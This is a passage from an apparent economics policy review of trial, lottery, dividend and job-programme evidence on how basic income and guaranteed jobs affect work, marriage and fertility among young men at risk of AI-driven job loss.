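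The payments lowered the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points relative to the $50 group, where 63% were in work. This estimate combines a fall of 2.3 points in participants' survey answers with a fall of 6.6 points in the payroll records that employers file with the states. The researchers could match only about two-thirds of participants to the payroll records, which also miss some contract and gig work. However, they found no sign that recipients had moved into that kind of work. The fall in employment is fairly well established, but its size remains uncertain.

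Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, from an average of 30 (counting people without jobs as working zero hours). Their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would have been. They received $11,400 a year more than the $50 group, so they gave up about 16 cents of other income for each extra dollar, and whole households gave up about 28 cents.

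Most of the reduction came from people leaving or not taking a main job, rather than dropping a second one. A typical spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the $50 group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Recipients were more likely to look for work, but they seem to have applied for fewer jobs.

Vivalt and colleagues tested whether cash lets people hold out for a better job offer. They found no improvement on 35 measures of job quality, including pay, training, stability and treatment by managers. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower among recipients, and the data rule out an increase of more than 58 cents. The payments raised the share of people who moved to a different local labour market from 12% to about 14%, but those places did not offer clearly better job prospects.

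To find out what people did with the extra time, the researchers asked them to record whole days in a phone app, in 15-minute blocks. Leisure increased most, followed by travel other than commuting. The increase in leisure was only weakly significant, so it is not certain that most of the extra time went there. The evidence is firmer that people did not put the time to more productive uses, because the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job-hunting or self-improvement.

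These averages combine very different decisions. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son, and Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, decided to take a break and told interviewers that he hadn't "been doing anything but playing a game really". Both choices count as lost work in the results, although far more people would object to Shawn's than to Nathan's.

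Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability than the $50 group, where 31% did. They may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses. Or people who were working less may have come to think of themselves as disabled, which would fit the suspicion that some men lose a job first and report a disability later. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the final survey. Recipients' wellbeing improved in the first year, but the gain had disappeared by the third.

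The reduction in employment grew during the trial and then shrank towards the end, when recipients were doing more to find jobs. After the payments stopped, payroll records still showed fewer recipients in work, but the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This is mild evidence against the fear that three years of cash would permanently detach people from work.

### Younger people, men and people without degrees

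The reduction in work seems to have been largest among people under 30 and people without a bachelor's degree. These estimates are based only on survey answers.

| Group at the start of the trial | Effect on share in work | Effect on weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −5 points | −2.2 |
| 30 and over | +1 point | −1.1 |
| No bachelor's degree | −4 points | −2.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | +1 point | −0.2 |
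| Men | 0 | −1.3 |
| Women and others | −3 points | −1.4 |

Vivalt and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. When researchers split a sample in many ways, some groups will differ by chance, and none of the effects in the table remains statistically significant after correcting for this. The differences in employment by age and education are more convincing than the differences in hours, which could easily be due to chance.

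The results for men are too imprecise to show that men respond less than women. The true effect on men's employment could be a rise or fall of a few percentage points, and the effect on their working hours could be anything from a fall of about 3.5 hours a week to a rise of nearly one. Each estimate also groups people by only one characteristic, so there is no estimate for young men without degrees.

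Recipients under 30 spent about 0.6 hours a week more on formal education, which might benefit them later, though this increase too could be due to chance. If it is real, it accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in their working hours. The trial found no increase in completed degrees in either age group. A five-point fall in employment means that one in 20 younger recipients was without a job they would otherwise have had, at an age when work experience is especially valuable.

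### Germany and Finland

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen (basic income pilot project) paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month after tax. The Frankfurt School, a business school whose researchers took part in the study, announced that recipients did not work less. The trial is often said to contradict the American result.

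*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same employment rate among recipients as in the comparison group. But recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, almost exactly the American figure. About 3% switched to part-time work, although that could be chance, and about 3% more were in training or education.

The employment results don't clearly conflict either. Only 107 people in the German analysis received the money, against 1,580 who didn't, so its estimate is uncertain by about five percentage points in each direction. That range includes the American fall of 4.1 points, so the two trials are compatible with the same modest effect on employment.

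If the difference in employment is real, the choice of participants could explain it. None of the Germans was unemployed at the start, while about 42% of the Americans had no job. Some of the American effect came from people taking longer to find work, which was unlikely in a group that already had jobs. The Germans also had no partner whose earnings they could rely on. Low-paid American jobs often have fixed hours, and at the start of the OpenResearch trial, 44% of those in work wanted more or fewer hours, so some may have quit because they couldn't cut back.

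The trials' results differ more clearly on wellbeing. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Maximilian Kasy, who worked on the German study, and Lukas Lehner report that German recipients had better mental health, a stronger sense of purpose and greater life satisfaction, and that much of the gain lasted after the payments ended. They suggest that payments must be generous and predictable for people to change their lives. This doesn't fully explain the American results, because OpenResearch also promised large payments for three years. However, the German payment was larger relative to income, at between 46% and 110% of it.

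Kasy and Lehner also doubt that cash alone is enough for the long-term unemployed, since it doesn't provide company, status or a daily routine. A German with a steady job already has these and can use the money to gain some freedom, but a 23-year-old who spends most of the day alone in his parents' house lacks them and already has plenty of free time.

Finland ran a trial with people whose situation was closer to that of a jobless young man. In 2017 and 2018 it gave a basic income to people on unemployment benefits, many of them long-term unemployed. They kept the payment if they found a job, which increased their financial gain from working. Bernhard and colleagues report that the trial had no effect on employment, while Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes the response as modest. Either way, letting people keep the payment did not bring many of them back to work. But the basic income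 mostly replaced benefits they already received, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when a jobless man with no benefits starts to receive money.

### Thirty American pilots

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counted 122 trials that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Some of the interest came from Silicon Valley. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that technology might displace enough workers to make a basic income necessary, and he later helped fund the OpenResearch study.

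Only 30 of the pilots assigned payments at random and published results on employment. On average, payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, but the median effect was a fall of 0.5 points. Results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.0.

Most of that range is probably noise. Half of the pilots paid 151 people or fewer. If a pilot had 150 people in each group and about 53% of them worked, the average rate at the start of these trials, the two groups' employment rates could easily differ by 11 points by chance, even if the money had no effect. An average of 37% of participants also stopped answering surveys. If people who found jobs were too busy to reply, or people who lost them were too discouraged, the results would be biased as well as imprecise.

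The average fall was 3.2 points in the four pilots that paid at least 500 people. These pilots deserve more weight than the other 26, but they don't independently support the OpenResearch result because they include it. The largest, in Los Angeles, paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year and lost touch with 55% of its original sample. A fall of a few points is still the best reading of this evidence, since it also matches older research on how people respond to extra income.

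In the average pilot, 71% of recipients were women and 74% had children. Corinth and Mayhew found no visible link between the share of women in a pilot and its effect on employment. This is weak evidence that men and women respond alike, because noise in the small pilots could hide a real difference. Very few trials would have included many childless men in their early twenties.

### Teenagers in Seattle and Denver

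Older experiments provide the most direct evidence on young people living with their parents. From 1968, the American and Canadian governments tested a negative income tax on low-income families. In Seattle and Denver, researchers also recorded what the families' older children did.

*The Effects on the Labor Supply of Young Nonheads* (West, 1980) covers young people who were over 16 and under 21 when their families joined the trial. They worked less when their families were eligible for payments, and there was no sign that more of them attended school. Somewhat less than half of the reduction came from students who would otherwise have worked while studying. If school attendance didn't rise, much of the rest probably came from young people who then neither worked nor studied, or who worked fewer hours.

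The payment went to the family, so the result fits the prediction that parents' support makes a young man slower to accept badly paid work. The result may not be purely an income effect, though. If a family lost part of its payment whenever a son earned money, his job added less to the household's income.

Another problem is that the groups in the Seattle half of the experiment differed before any payments began. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) found that, among two-parent families in Seattle, men in families due to receive payments already earned less than men in the comparison group and were more likely to be on welfare.

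The timing of enrolment probably explains this. Seattle's entire comparison group joined in December 1970, but half the families in the payment group joined between August and October 1971. In the meantime, mass layoffs at the aircraft maker Boeing helped push local unemployment to 14%. Riddell and Riddell found a similar failure in Gary, Indiana, where the steel industry collapsed during enrolment.

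They tested parents, not teenagers, but West's teenagers came from the same kinds of families, so Seattle's recession may have caused some of the fall in work that West attributed to the payments. The Denver half of the experiment looks more reliable, so the finding still has some value, but it pools both sexes and comes from a single experiment half a century ago.

Riddell and Riddell also re-estimated the effects on parents in the places where random assignment seems to have worked. They recovered paper records from an archive for Manitoba, in Canada, which increased the number of couples by about 65% to 821. Fathers' working hours fell by 10% (about 3.3 hours a week) in Denver and 8% (about 2.4 hours a week) in Manitoba. The fall in New Jersey was too small to distinguish from chance. Mothers' hours fell by 21% to 36% across the three experiments.

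Earlier reviews had concluded that the effects were mostly small or insignificant, partly because the original New Jersey analysis left out about half of the families. The new estimates for fathers in Denver and Manitoba are larger than the OpenResearch estimate for men. Economists would expect a larger effect from a negative income tax, because it adds a substitution effect to the income effect, but the men, the payments and the period also differed.

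### Marriage, separation and births

The OpenResearch study found no clear overall effect of the payments on relationships, though steady money might make a young man a more attractive partner or make it easier for either partner to leave. About 28% of the $50 group had a spouse, 10% were divorced and 58% were in a relationship of some kind. The payments changed each share by about one percentage point or less, and all three changes could be due to chance.

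Recipients started and ended slightly more relationships, and they were more likely to say they had ended one themselves. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, it would make sense for people with some money of their own to be choosier about partners, as they were about jobs.

*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study the people who lived with recipients. The payments had no overall effect on whether households stayed together. There is only suggestive evidence that they led recipients to trust their partners more and get on better with them.

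Other members of the household together earned about $1,700 a year less, and they were significantly more likely to be in education or training. Unlike West's finding, this second finding suggests that one person's payment can help someone else in the home to study. But these household members included partners as well as adult children, so it isn't clear that paying a mother would help her jobless son return to college.

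Vivalt and colleagues report that a companion study of parents and children in the trial found no substantial change in fertility. This is surprising because, during the fracking boom, a 10% rise in earnings per person came with roughly 12% more births. After allowing for the work they gave up, recipients' households were about $8,200 a year, or 17%, better off than the $50 group. If they had responded as people did to the fracking boom, they would have had about a fifth more births.

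The obvious difference is that the payments had an end date. A child needs support for 18 years or more, and a couple who conceived halfway through the trial would have had less than a year of payments left after the birth. Fracking also created jobs for men, and couples may have expected those to last. A permanent payment could therefore raise births even though these payments didn't.

Baby's First Years, a longer trial in four American cities, pays one group of low-income mothers $333 a month and another group $20 a month for about six years after a birth. The larger payment had no detectable effect on whether mothers worked. The trial doesn't pay fathers, and since every participant had just had a baby, it can't show whether money leads childless couples to start a family.

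The strongest claim that cash breaks up families comes from the trials in Seattle and Denver. The original researchers reported that payments dramatically increased the rate at which marriages ended, and the finding helped turn Congress against a negative income tax. The claim was plausible, because a guaranteed income makes it easier for an unhappy spouse to live alone.

Riddell and Riddell analysed Seattle and Denver separately. They estimated that payments raised the share of couples who separated by 4 percentage points in the two cities combined, 7 points in Seattle and 1.5 points in Denver. The Denver rise could easily be due to chance. In Manitoba there was almost no difference. Since random assignment seems to have failed in Seattle, and a recession can strain marriages, the evidence that the payments caused the separations is now weak. A small effect is still possible, because the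 Denver estimate isn't precise enough to exclude one.

In Manitoba, payments seem to have made marriages happier. After about two years, the share of people satisfied with their marriage was higher than in the comparison group, by 12 percentage points among women and 7 among men. Women were also much more likely to be satisfied with their husbands' help around the house.

These couples already had children, so the results measure whether cash keeps families together, not whether it helps single men start them. The OpenResearch study is better evidence on single men, and it found no sign that $1,000 a month for three years makes people more likely to marry.

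### From a three-year trial to a permanent payment

A short trial could underestimate how much less people would work if payments were permanent, because a man who knows that his payments will stop in three years has a good reason to keep his job. It could also overestimate the effect, because someone who wants a year off at some point in his life might take it while the money lasts.

Economic theory suggests that people should save most of a temporary payment and spend it gradually over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculated that recipients should have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the other group, but they saved almost none. Since recipients treated the payments as ordinary income, their behaviour may be a better guide to how people would respond to a permanent scheme than the theory implies.

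Trial evidence is a less useful guide to decisions that depend on the distant future. A 19-year-old who expected $1,000 a month for life might choose a different career, skip college or take longer over it. The Denver experiment promised a few families payments for 20 years, but the organisers abandoned that part. Lottery prizes and permanent dividends offer more evidence on money that lasts.

Trials are also too small to change the labour market around them. The German trial paid about a hundred people in a country of more than 80 million, so no employer had to raise wages to replace them. If a universal payment led millions of people to work less, wages might rise and draw some of them back to work. But a young man might also find it easier to stay at home if several of his friends were doing the same. A national scheme would also need taxes, which none of these trials imposed on the people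 they paid.

The effect of cash payments on employment also depends on the job market. According to OpenResearch, the share of the $50 group in work rose from 59% at the start of the trial to 74% by the end, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Pay for low-income workers was also rising quickly. Recipients who worked less were mostly giving up jobs they could have had. If AI left far fewer entry-level jobs, the same payment would probably reduce young men's employment by less. They would also need the money for longer, and the trials provide little evidence of how men in their twenties would cope with many years of cash and no work.

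## Lottery prizes and permanent dividends

Cash trials are short and enroll too few people to affect wages. Lotteries and dividends each make up for one of these weaknesses. A large lottery prize can support someone for decades, and winners are chosen at random. A dividend can go to a whole population every year with no end date, as Alaska's has since 1982. Neither is a universal basic income, because lotteries pay only a few people and Alaska's dividend is too small to live on.

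### Swedish winners

The most detailed evidence on family formation comes from Sweden. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) studied about 77,000 people who were aged 18 to 44 when they took part in one of three lotteries between 1986 and 2011. They compared only players who had the same chance of a large prize, such as people with the same number of tickets in the same draw. They then used population registers to track who married, divorced or had children in the ten years after the lottery.

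The table shows the effect of winning one million kronor after tax, or about $140,000. That is more than five years' income for a typical Swedish adult.

| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried men who marry | +2.9 points | +4.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Unmarried women who marry | +1.2 points | +0.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Married men who divorce | −2.0 points | −4.3 points | −6.4 points |
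| Married women who divorce | +3.7 points | +2.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Children born per 100 men | +2.1 | +4.3 | +5.6 |
| Children born per 100 women | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Most clearly, male winners married more in the first five years and had more children throughout. The prize raised unmarried men's chance of marrying within five years by about 30% relative to the usual 16% or so. The effect seems concentrated among men with below-median incomes. Winning also raised single people's chance of moving in with a partner by about as much as it raised marriage, so the money did more than lead cohabiting couples to marry. More marriages and fewer divorces account for roughly 20% to 40% of the extra births to men.

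For women, the only clear effect was on divorce. The prize nearly doubled a married woman's chance of divorcing within two years, from a baseline of 4%, but there was no difference after ten years. The money probably helped some women, especially those with low incomes, leave marriages that were already failing. The apparent fall in men's divorces is less reliable, because it shrinks by two-thirds without the largest prizes.

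The differences between men and women in marriage and births could still be due to chance. Only the difference in divorce is statistically convincing.

These results also bear on why men's earnings affect marriage. In Becker's theory, a higher wage makes a man more likely to marry because the couple gains more from specialising. A lottery prize doesn't change his wage, yet male winners were more likely to marry. Cesarini and colleagues think the result fits better with Valerie Oppenheimer's argument that people put off marriage until a man's long-term finances look secure.

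### American and Taiwanese winners

In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025) used the tax records of about 888,000 Americans who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery at ages 25 to 44. The records don't show how many tickets people bought, so the researchers compared winners of larger prizes with winners of smaller ones, then used people who won six years later to remove any differences the prizes hadn't caused.

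For every $100,000 won, the share of unmarried winners who were married a year later rose by 2.4 percentage points among men and 3.0 among women. By the fifth year the effect had shrunk to 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, and the figure for women could be due to chance. About half of the decline came from new marriages breaking up, and the rest from couples who would have married later anyway.

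Bulman and colleagues conclude that American men and women respond alike, and attribute the contrast with Sweden to differences in law and society. But the five-year estimates aren't precise enough to show that the two countries differ in this way.

The American study also estimates the effect for men with no earnings before they won, the closest match to young men outside work. For every $100,000 won, their marriage rate rose by 6.0 percentage points after one year and 5.7 after five. This is much more than for other men, but the true five-year effect could be from about 1 point to 11. The estimate also covers only men who filed a tax return, and men with no income often don't need to file one.

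American lottery winners had children sooner. Among those without children, the share who had a baby in the year after the win rose by 0.9 percentage points per $100,000 won, from about 4.5%. Over five years, however, there was no clear increase in the number of children, and the data rule out more than about one extra child per 100 winners. The winners who had children sooner were unusually likely to be neither working nor studying afterwards, so the money may have let them stay at home with a young child.

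In Taiwan, lottery winners did have more children. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) followed about 407,000 winners aged 20 to 44 in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*. Taiwanese shops print lottery numbers on receipts, so people can win a prize by buying groceries. These winners therefore resemble the general population more closely than people who choose to gamble do.

A prize of 5 million Taiwan dollars, about $165,000, led to 6.3 extra children per 100 winners within six years. Most were first children, with 10.2 extra births per 100 winners who had been childless and 3.2 per 100 who were already parents. The effect was about twice as large among winners in their twenties as among older winners. The prize raised the share of single men who married by 5.0 percentage points and had no clear effect on marriage among single women. Marriage accounted for about 42% of the extra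 births to single men.

Tsai and colleagues compared the three countries after adjusting for local prices. Within five years, $100,000 in winnings led to 2.0 extra children per 100 winners in Taiwan, 2.5 in Sweden and 0.1 in the United States. The cost of raising children doesn't explain the smaller American effect, because American parents get the least government help and so should have responded most. Tsai and colleagues suggest that marriage is less likely to lead to children in the United States, but this nearly restates the difference it is meant to explain.

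### Work after a windfall

Lottery winners work somewhat less. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that lottery studies and the negative income tax experiments both suggest a modest income effect, with a 10% rise in unearned income lowering earnings by about 1%. This rule is hard to apply to a young man who starts with no unearned income, because any payment would be an infinite percentage increase.

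Cesarini and colleagues report that Swedish winners cut back on work immediately and that the reduction then stayed quite stable. American winners' earnings also remained lower. In the OpenResearch trial, by contrast, the gap in employment narrowed as the payments neared their end. If people respond to a permanent payment as they do to a prize, they would keep working less for as long as the payments continued.

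### Alaska's dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil royalties in a fund and pays some of the returns to nearly everyone who has lived in the state for at least a year, including children. The payment has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. An average family gets about $3,900 a year.

Almost every Alaskan gets the dividend, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare Alaskans who received it with a group who did not. They compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. In their main estimate, the dividend raised the share of Alaskans in work by 0.1 percentage points, which is effectively zero. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 points, or 17%. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who would otherwise not have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

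Jones and Marinescu calculate that if Alaskans had responded to the dividend as Swedish lottery winners did to their prizes, employment would have fallen by 1.7 percentage points. That is about 0.4 points for every $1,000 a family receives each year, close to the effect in the OpenResearch trial. But families also spend the dividend, which creates work for other people. Estimates from earlier research imply that this spending would have raised employment by 1.0 point, leaving a net loss of 0.7 points.

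Jones and Marinescu find some support for this explanation, though they describe the evidence as only suggestive. Employment seemed to fall in industries that sell mainly outside Alaska, which gain little from local spending, but not in those that serve local customers. Some of their alternative estimates show employment rising by as much as 2.8 points, which is hard to attribute to a dividend of this size. With only one state to study, and an unusual one, the comparison may not be very precise.

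The effect on employment could be worse under a national basic income than under Alaska's dividend. Alaska pays its dividend out of investment returns, which gives families more to spend without raising taxes. A tax-funded basic income would move money from taxpayers to recipients, so it would increase demand only if recipients spent more of each dollar than taxpayers would have. If AI could do much of the work needed to meet that demand, the extra spending would create fewer jobs.

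The dividend is also small. Even the 2015 payment came to about $170 a month per person, which few young men could live on. Alaska's experience is good evidence that a small permanent payment to everyone needn't reduce total employment, but it is little guide to the effects of $1,000 a month. Jones and Marinescu's main results also cover all Alaskans, so young men could have worked less while other people worked more.

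### When everyone gets the money

A lottery prize raises the winner's income relative to other men's, whereas a basic income would pay his rivals too. Suppose one man has $20,000 a year and another has $40,000. If the first wins a prize worth $12,000 a year, the gap between them shrinks from $20,000 to $8,000. If both men receive $12,000, the gap is still $20,000.

Whether the universal payment helps the poorer man marry depends on what was stopping him. If women prefer richer men, he is still the less attractive choice. If a couple won't marry until he has at least $30,000, the universal payment helps him as much as the prize did. Cesarini and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and warn that their estimates are probably an upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth.

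There is some evidence for both. In the United States, the effect on marriage stopped growing once prizes reached about $250,000 to $500,000, which suggests that people need enough money to marry but gain little from having more. But Swedish women who won the lottery went on to marry men with higher incomes, as one would expect if money helps people compete for partners. The fracking boom is a closer parallel to a universal payment because it raised many local men's pay at once. It increased births but not marriages, although the earlier coal boom did increase marriage.

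The increase in births therefore seems more likely to carry over to a universal payment than the increase in marriage. Even if the effect on marriage disappeared, the Swedish estimates imply that about 60% to 80% of the extra births to men could remain. The true figure may be lower, because a prize may also help a man find a partner to live with, and Swedes often have children without marrying. The lottery evidence suggests that a universal payment would lead Americans to have their first child sooner, without making their families much larger.

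A basic income could also increase divorce. In the United States, winning the lottery led to more divorces only in states where one spouse could keep more than half of the prize. Under a basic income, each spouse would receive a separate payment and keep it after a divorce.

The size of the lottery prizes is less of a problem than it seems, because a permanent dividend can be worth more. At 2.5% interest, $1,000 a month from age 20 to age 80 is worth about $370,000 today, more than twice the Swedish or Taiwanese prize. Spread over 20 years at 2% interest, the Swedish prize of $140,000 is worth about $700 a month. The OpenResearch trial paid each recipient only $36,000 over three years and did not raise marriage rates. American lottery prizes of $10,000 to $50,000 had no clear effect on marriage either, so the trial is weak evidence about what a permanent payment would do.

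One advantage of a lump sum is that a winner can put down a deposit on a home immediately, while someone with a monthly payment has to save. This could matter a lot, because the effects of winning on marriage in the United States and on births in Taiwan were largest among people without savings or investments. But one of the Swedish lotteries pays some winners 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years, and Cesarini and colleagues report little evidence that instalments work differently from lump sums.

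Winners are also older than the young men most at risk from AI. Their average age was about 36 in the American study, 34 in the Swedish and 32 in the Taiwanese. The age difference probably makes the marriage estimates too low for young men, since the American effect was larger and lasted longer among winners under 35. But the American study's main results exclude people under 25, and at 20 many men aren't yet thinking about marriage.

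Employment is a more serious difference. About 84% of the American winners had earnings before they won, so most of the evidence concerns men who had a job, or at least a recent work history, as well as a windfall. A displaced young man on a basic income might have only the payment, and a partner may care whether he has a job as well as how much income he has. The large estimate for American men without earnings suggests that money alone can help, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

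## Evaluations of guaranteed and subsidised jobs

A job guarantee is meant to replace a displaced young man's job as well as his income, which cash alone would not do. Few governments have promised work to everyone eligible, and the best evidence on such guarantees comes from one small Austrian town where most participants were middle-aged. Evidence on young men comes mainly from temporary subsidised jobs.

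### The guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, a settlement in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl in Lower Austria, lost its factory during the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda and other researchers recorded what long unemployment did to the residents. Jahoda later argued that besides pay, people need the daily structure, contact with others, shared purpose, recognition and activity that work gives them.

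From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped to design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise. Everyone who received an offer after the training accepted it, although they could have refused without losing benefits. The jobs paid the minimum wage for the occupation, around €1,500 a month, less than half the local average.

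Kasy and Lehner sorted the 62 people who were eligible at the start into pairs of similar age, sex, education, health and work history. A random draw decided which member of each pair started first, and the other started four months later. In February 2021 the early starters had worked for about two months, while the late starters were only beginning their training. The early starters had an average income of €1,280 a month, €392 more than the late starters. They also reported more activity, more recognition from other people and less financial strain. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.73, against 0.58 for the late starters. Differences in anxiety, depression and daily structure were small enough to be due to chance, and only about 43 people answered these questions.

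The late starters knew that they would soon have jobs, which might already have improved their mood. To allow for this, Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no guarantee. A year later, participants still reported more of the benefits that Jahoda described than people in those towns did, and they rated their own social status higher. This comparison is less reliable, because only 30% of the people approached in the other towns replied.

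Some of the improvement could have come from the extra €392 rather than the work. An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, which Kasy and Lehner cite, separated the two effects by giving some people paid work and others similar amounts of money without work. Paid work improved wellbeing considerably more than money alone. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill the day, but the same is true of some young men who live with their parents and spend most of their time alone.

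The table shows how people in Gramatneusiedl and the comparison towns spent an average of about 1,250 days.

| | Gramatneusiedl | Comparison towns |
|---|---|---|
| In a subsidised job | 556 | 38 |
| In an ordinary job | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employed | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

Participants spent 555 more days in work, but 518 of those days, or 93%, were in subsidised jobs. The rise of 29 days in ordinary jobs could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The guarantee ended long-term unemployment for most participants by employing them directly, but did little to move them into other work. Kasy and Lehner say this was the aim, since many participants were unlikely to find an ordinary job.

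The participants' average age was about 45, and 58% were men. On average, they had been unemployed for roughly four and a half of the previous ten years. For someone with that history, three years of useful, sociable work is a good result even if it doesn't lead to another job. A 22-year-old has more than 40 years of working life ahead of him, so what he can do after the guaranteed job ends matters much more.

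### The Civilian Conservation Corps

The largest programme for young men was the Civilian Conservation Corps, which the US government ran from 1933 to 1942. It recruited about three million men, mostly aged 17 to 25, who had to be poor, unemployed and unmarried. They lived in Army-run camps and planted forests, built parks and repaired land damaged by the Dust Bowl. Each man earned $30 a month and had to send $25 of it to his family. The Corps also provided food, medical care and classes.

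*The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) linked the records of men who served in the Civilian Conservation Corps in Colorado and New Mexico to census, pension and death records. Longer service did not improve their employment or wages in the short term, but each year in the Corps raised a man's lifetime earnings by about 5% and lengthened his life by about a year. The difference in survival appeared only after the men reached their mid-fifties, so a ten-year evaluation would have missed it.

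Aizer and colleagues had no suitable group of men who had stayed out of the Corps, so they compared men who served longer with men who left sooner. This comparison could be misleading if healthier or more determined men stayed longer. However, many left for reasons such as a camp closing or a death in the family, and the men who stayed had no consistent advantage at the start. Adjusting for family background, education and conditions in the camp barely changed the results. They also checked their method against a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern training programme modelled on the CCC, and found little sign of bias.

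The benefits probably came largely from better health and from men moving to richer areas. Many recruits arrived undernourished, so regular meals may have helped them more than they would help most young men today. The recruits who were in their early twenties in 1940 also spent most of their careers in an economy where employers wanted more workers. If AI reduces demand for labour, better health should still lengthen men's lives, but it may raise their earnings less.

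Marriage is not among the study's main outcomes, although every recruit was single when he joined. That is a pity, because the CCC is one of the few programmes big and old enough to show whether a temporary job helps men start families.

### Six-month jobs in Britain

Britain has twice offered subsidised jobs to large numbers of unemployed young people. The Future Jobs Fund created about 105,000 jobs between October 2009 and March 2011, mainly in public bodies and charities. They lasted at least six months, took up at least 25 hours a week and paid at least the minimum wage. They had to benefit the local community and could not be jobs that would have existed anyway.

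*Impacts and Costs and Benefits of the Future Jobs Fund* (2012), the government's evaluation, covers 12,130 participants aged 20 to 24, of whom 8,830 were men. It compares them with unemployed people who had similar backgrounds and work histories but were mostly a few years older. During the first six months, participants were 25 percentage points less likely to be in an ordinary job, because some would have found one if they had kept looking, which economists call the lock-in effect. Over the next 18 months, they were about 10 points more likely to be in an ordinary job.

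Over two years, the average participant lost 45 days of ordinary work during the placement and gained 57 afterwards, a net gain of 12 days. Participants did not make up the lost time until week 89. At the end of the two years, they were still 11 percentage points more likely to be in an ordinary job, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking. If the gap lasted another year, they would gain a further 39 days on average.

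Results were slightly better for men (a net gain of 15 days) than for women (a net loss of 3), but the difference could be due to chance.

Kickstart, a similar scheme during the pandemic but with many private employers, provided 163,000 placements for people aged 16 to 24 on Universal Credit. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Kickstart Scheme* (2024), taking part led to 11 more people in every 100 being in unsubsidised work after two years. The effect seemed larger for people who usually do worse in the labour market. But only three more in every 100 had stopped claiming Universal Credit, which tops up low wages. Anyone with any earnings in a month was counted as employed, so many of the extra jobs may have been part-time or badly paid.

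These results are better than usual for public employment programmes. Kasy and Lehner's review of earlier research concludes that such programmes generally don't improve people's chances of finding ordinary work, although some American trials found gains for the most disadvantaged. The British studies may overstate the benefits because neither assigned places at random. About 16% of people who started Kickstart had a degree, compared with 3% of those whom jobcentres never referred to it. The researchers adjusted for education and work history, but employers said they chose people largely for their attitude, which the records don't measure. An effect of several points is plausible, but 11 points may be too high.

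### Jobs as a way to prevent violence

Some American programmes have offered jobs to young people partly to keep them out of danger. *The Effects of Youth Employment* (Gelber 2016) lists three possible benefits of such jobs: immediate income, experience that helps later, and keeping young people "out of trouble". The evidence is stronger for keeping them out of trouble than for improving their later employment. New York awards places on its summer jobs programme by lottery, and young people who won a place were less likely to go to prison or die in the following years, but they did not earn more. A trial of summer jobs in Chicago also found fewer arrests for violent crime.

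READI Chicago offered a longer subsidised job and cognitive behavioural therapy to men at very high risk of being involved in shootings. Arrests for shootings appeared to fall, but the trial found no clear change in its overall measure of serious violence. Because the men were offered both together, the trial can't separate the effect of the job from that of the therapy.

These results matter because import competition raised deaths among young men, including from homicide and drugs. A job that leaves a man's later earnings unchanged may still be worthwhile if it keeps him alive or out of prison. But the benefit depends on how likely he was to die or go to prison without the job, so it would be much smaller for an unemployed graduate or a man who spends his days at home playing games.

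### Britain's new Jobs Guarantee

The British government is now funding guaranteed jobs again, as part of a package called the Youth Guarantee. Its Jobs Guarantee pays the full cost of a six-month job, for up to 25 hours a week at the minimum wage. *Jobs Guarantee grant guidance* describes the original scheme, which was to provide 55,000 jobs over three years for people aged 18 to 21 who had been on Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months. The government has since raised the age limit to 24 and the target to more than 90,000 jobs by March 2029.

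The scheme began in six areas, and the government announced the first starters in August 2026. Those at the chemist chain Boots took administrative, retail and warehouse roles, according to *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people*. The government began to extend the scheme across Great Britain at the end of November. In *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions calls the first phase successful but gives no more exact figure than "hundreds" for the young people who had started work. The Future Jobs Fund grew much faster, with more than 12,000 people starting in its sixth month.

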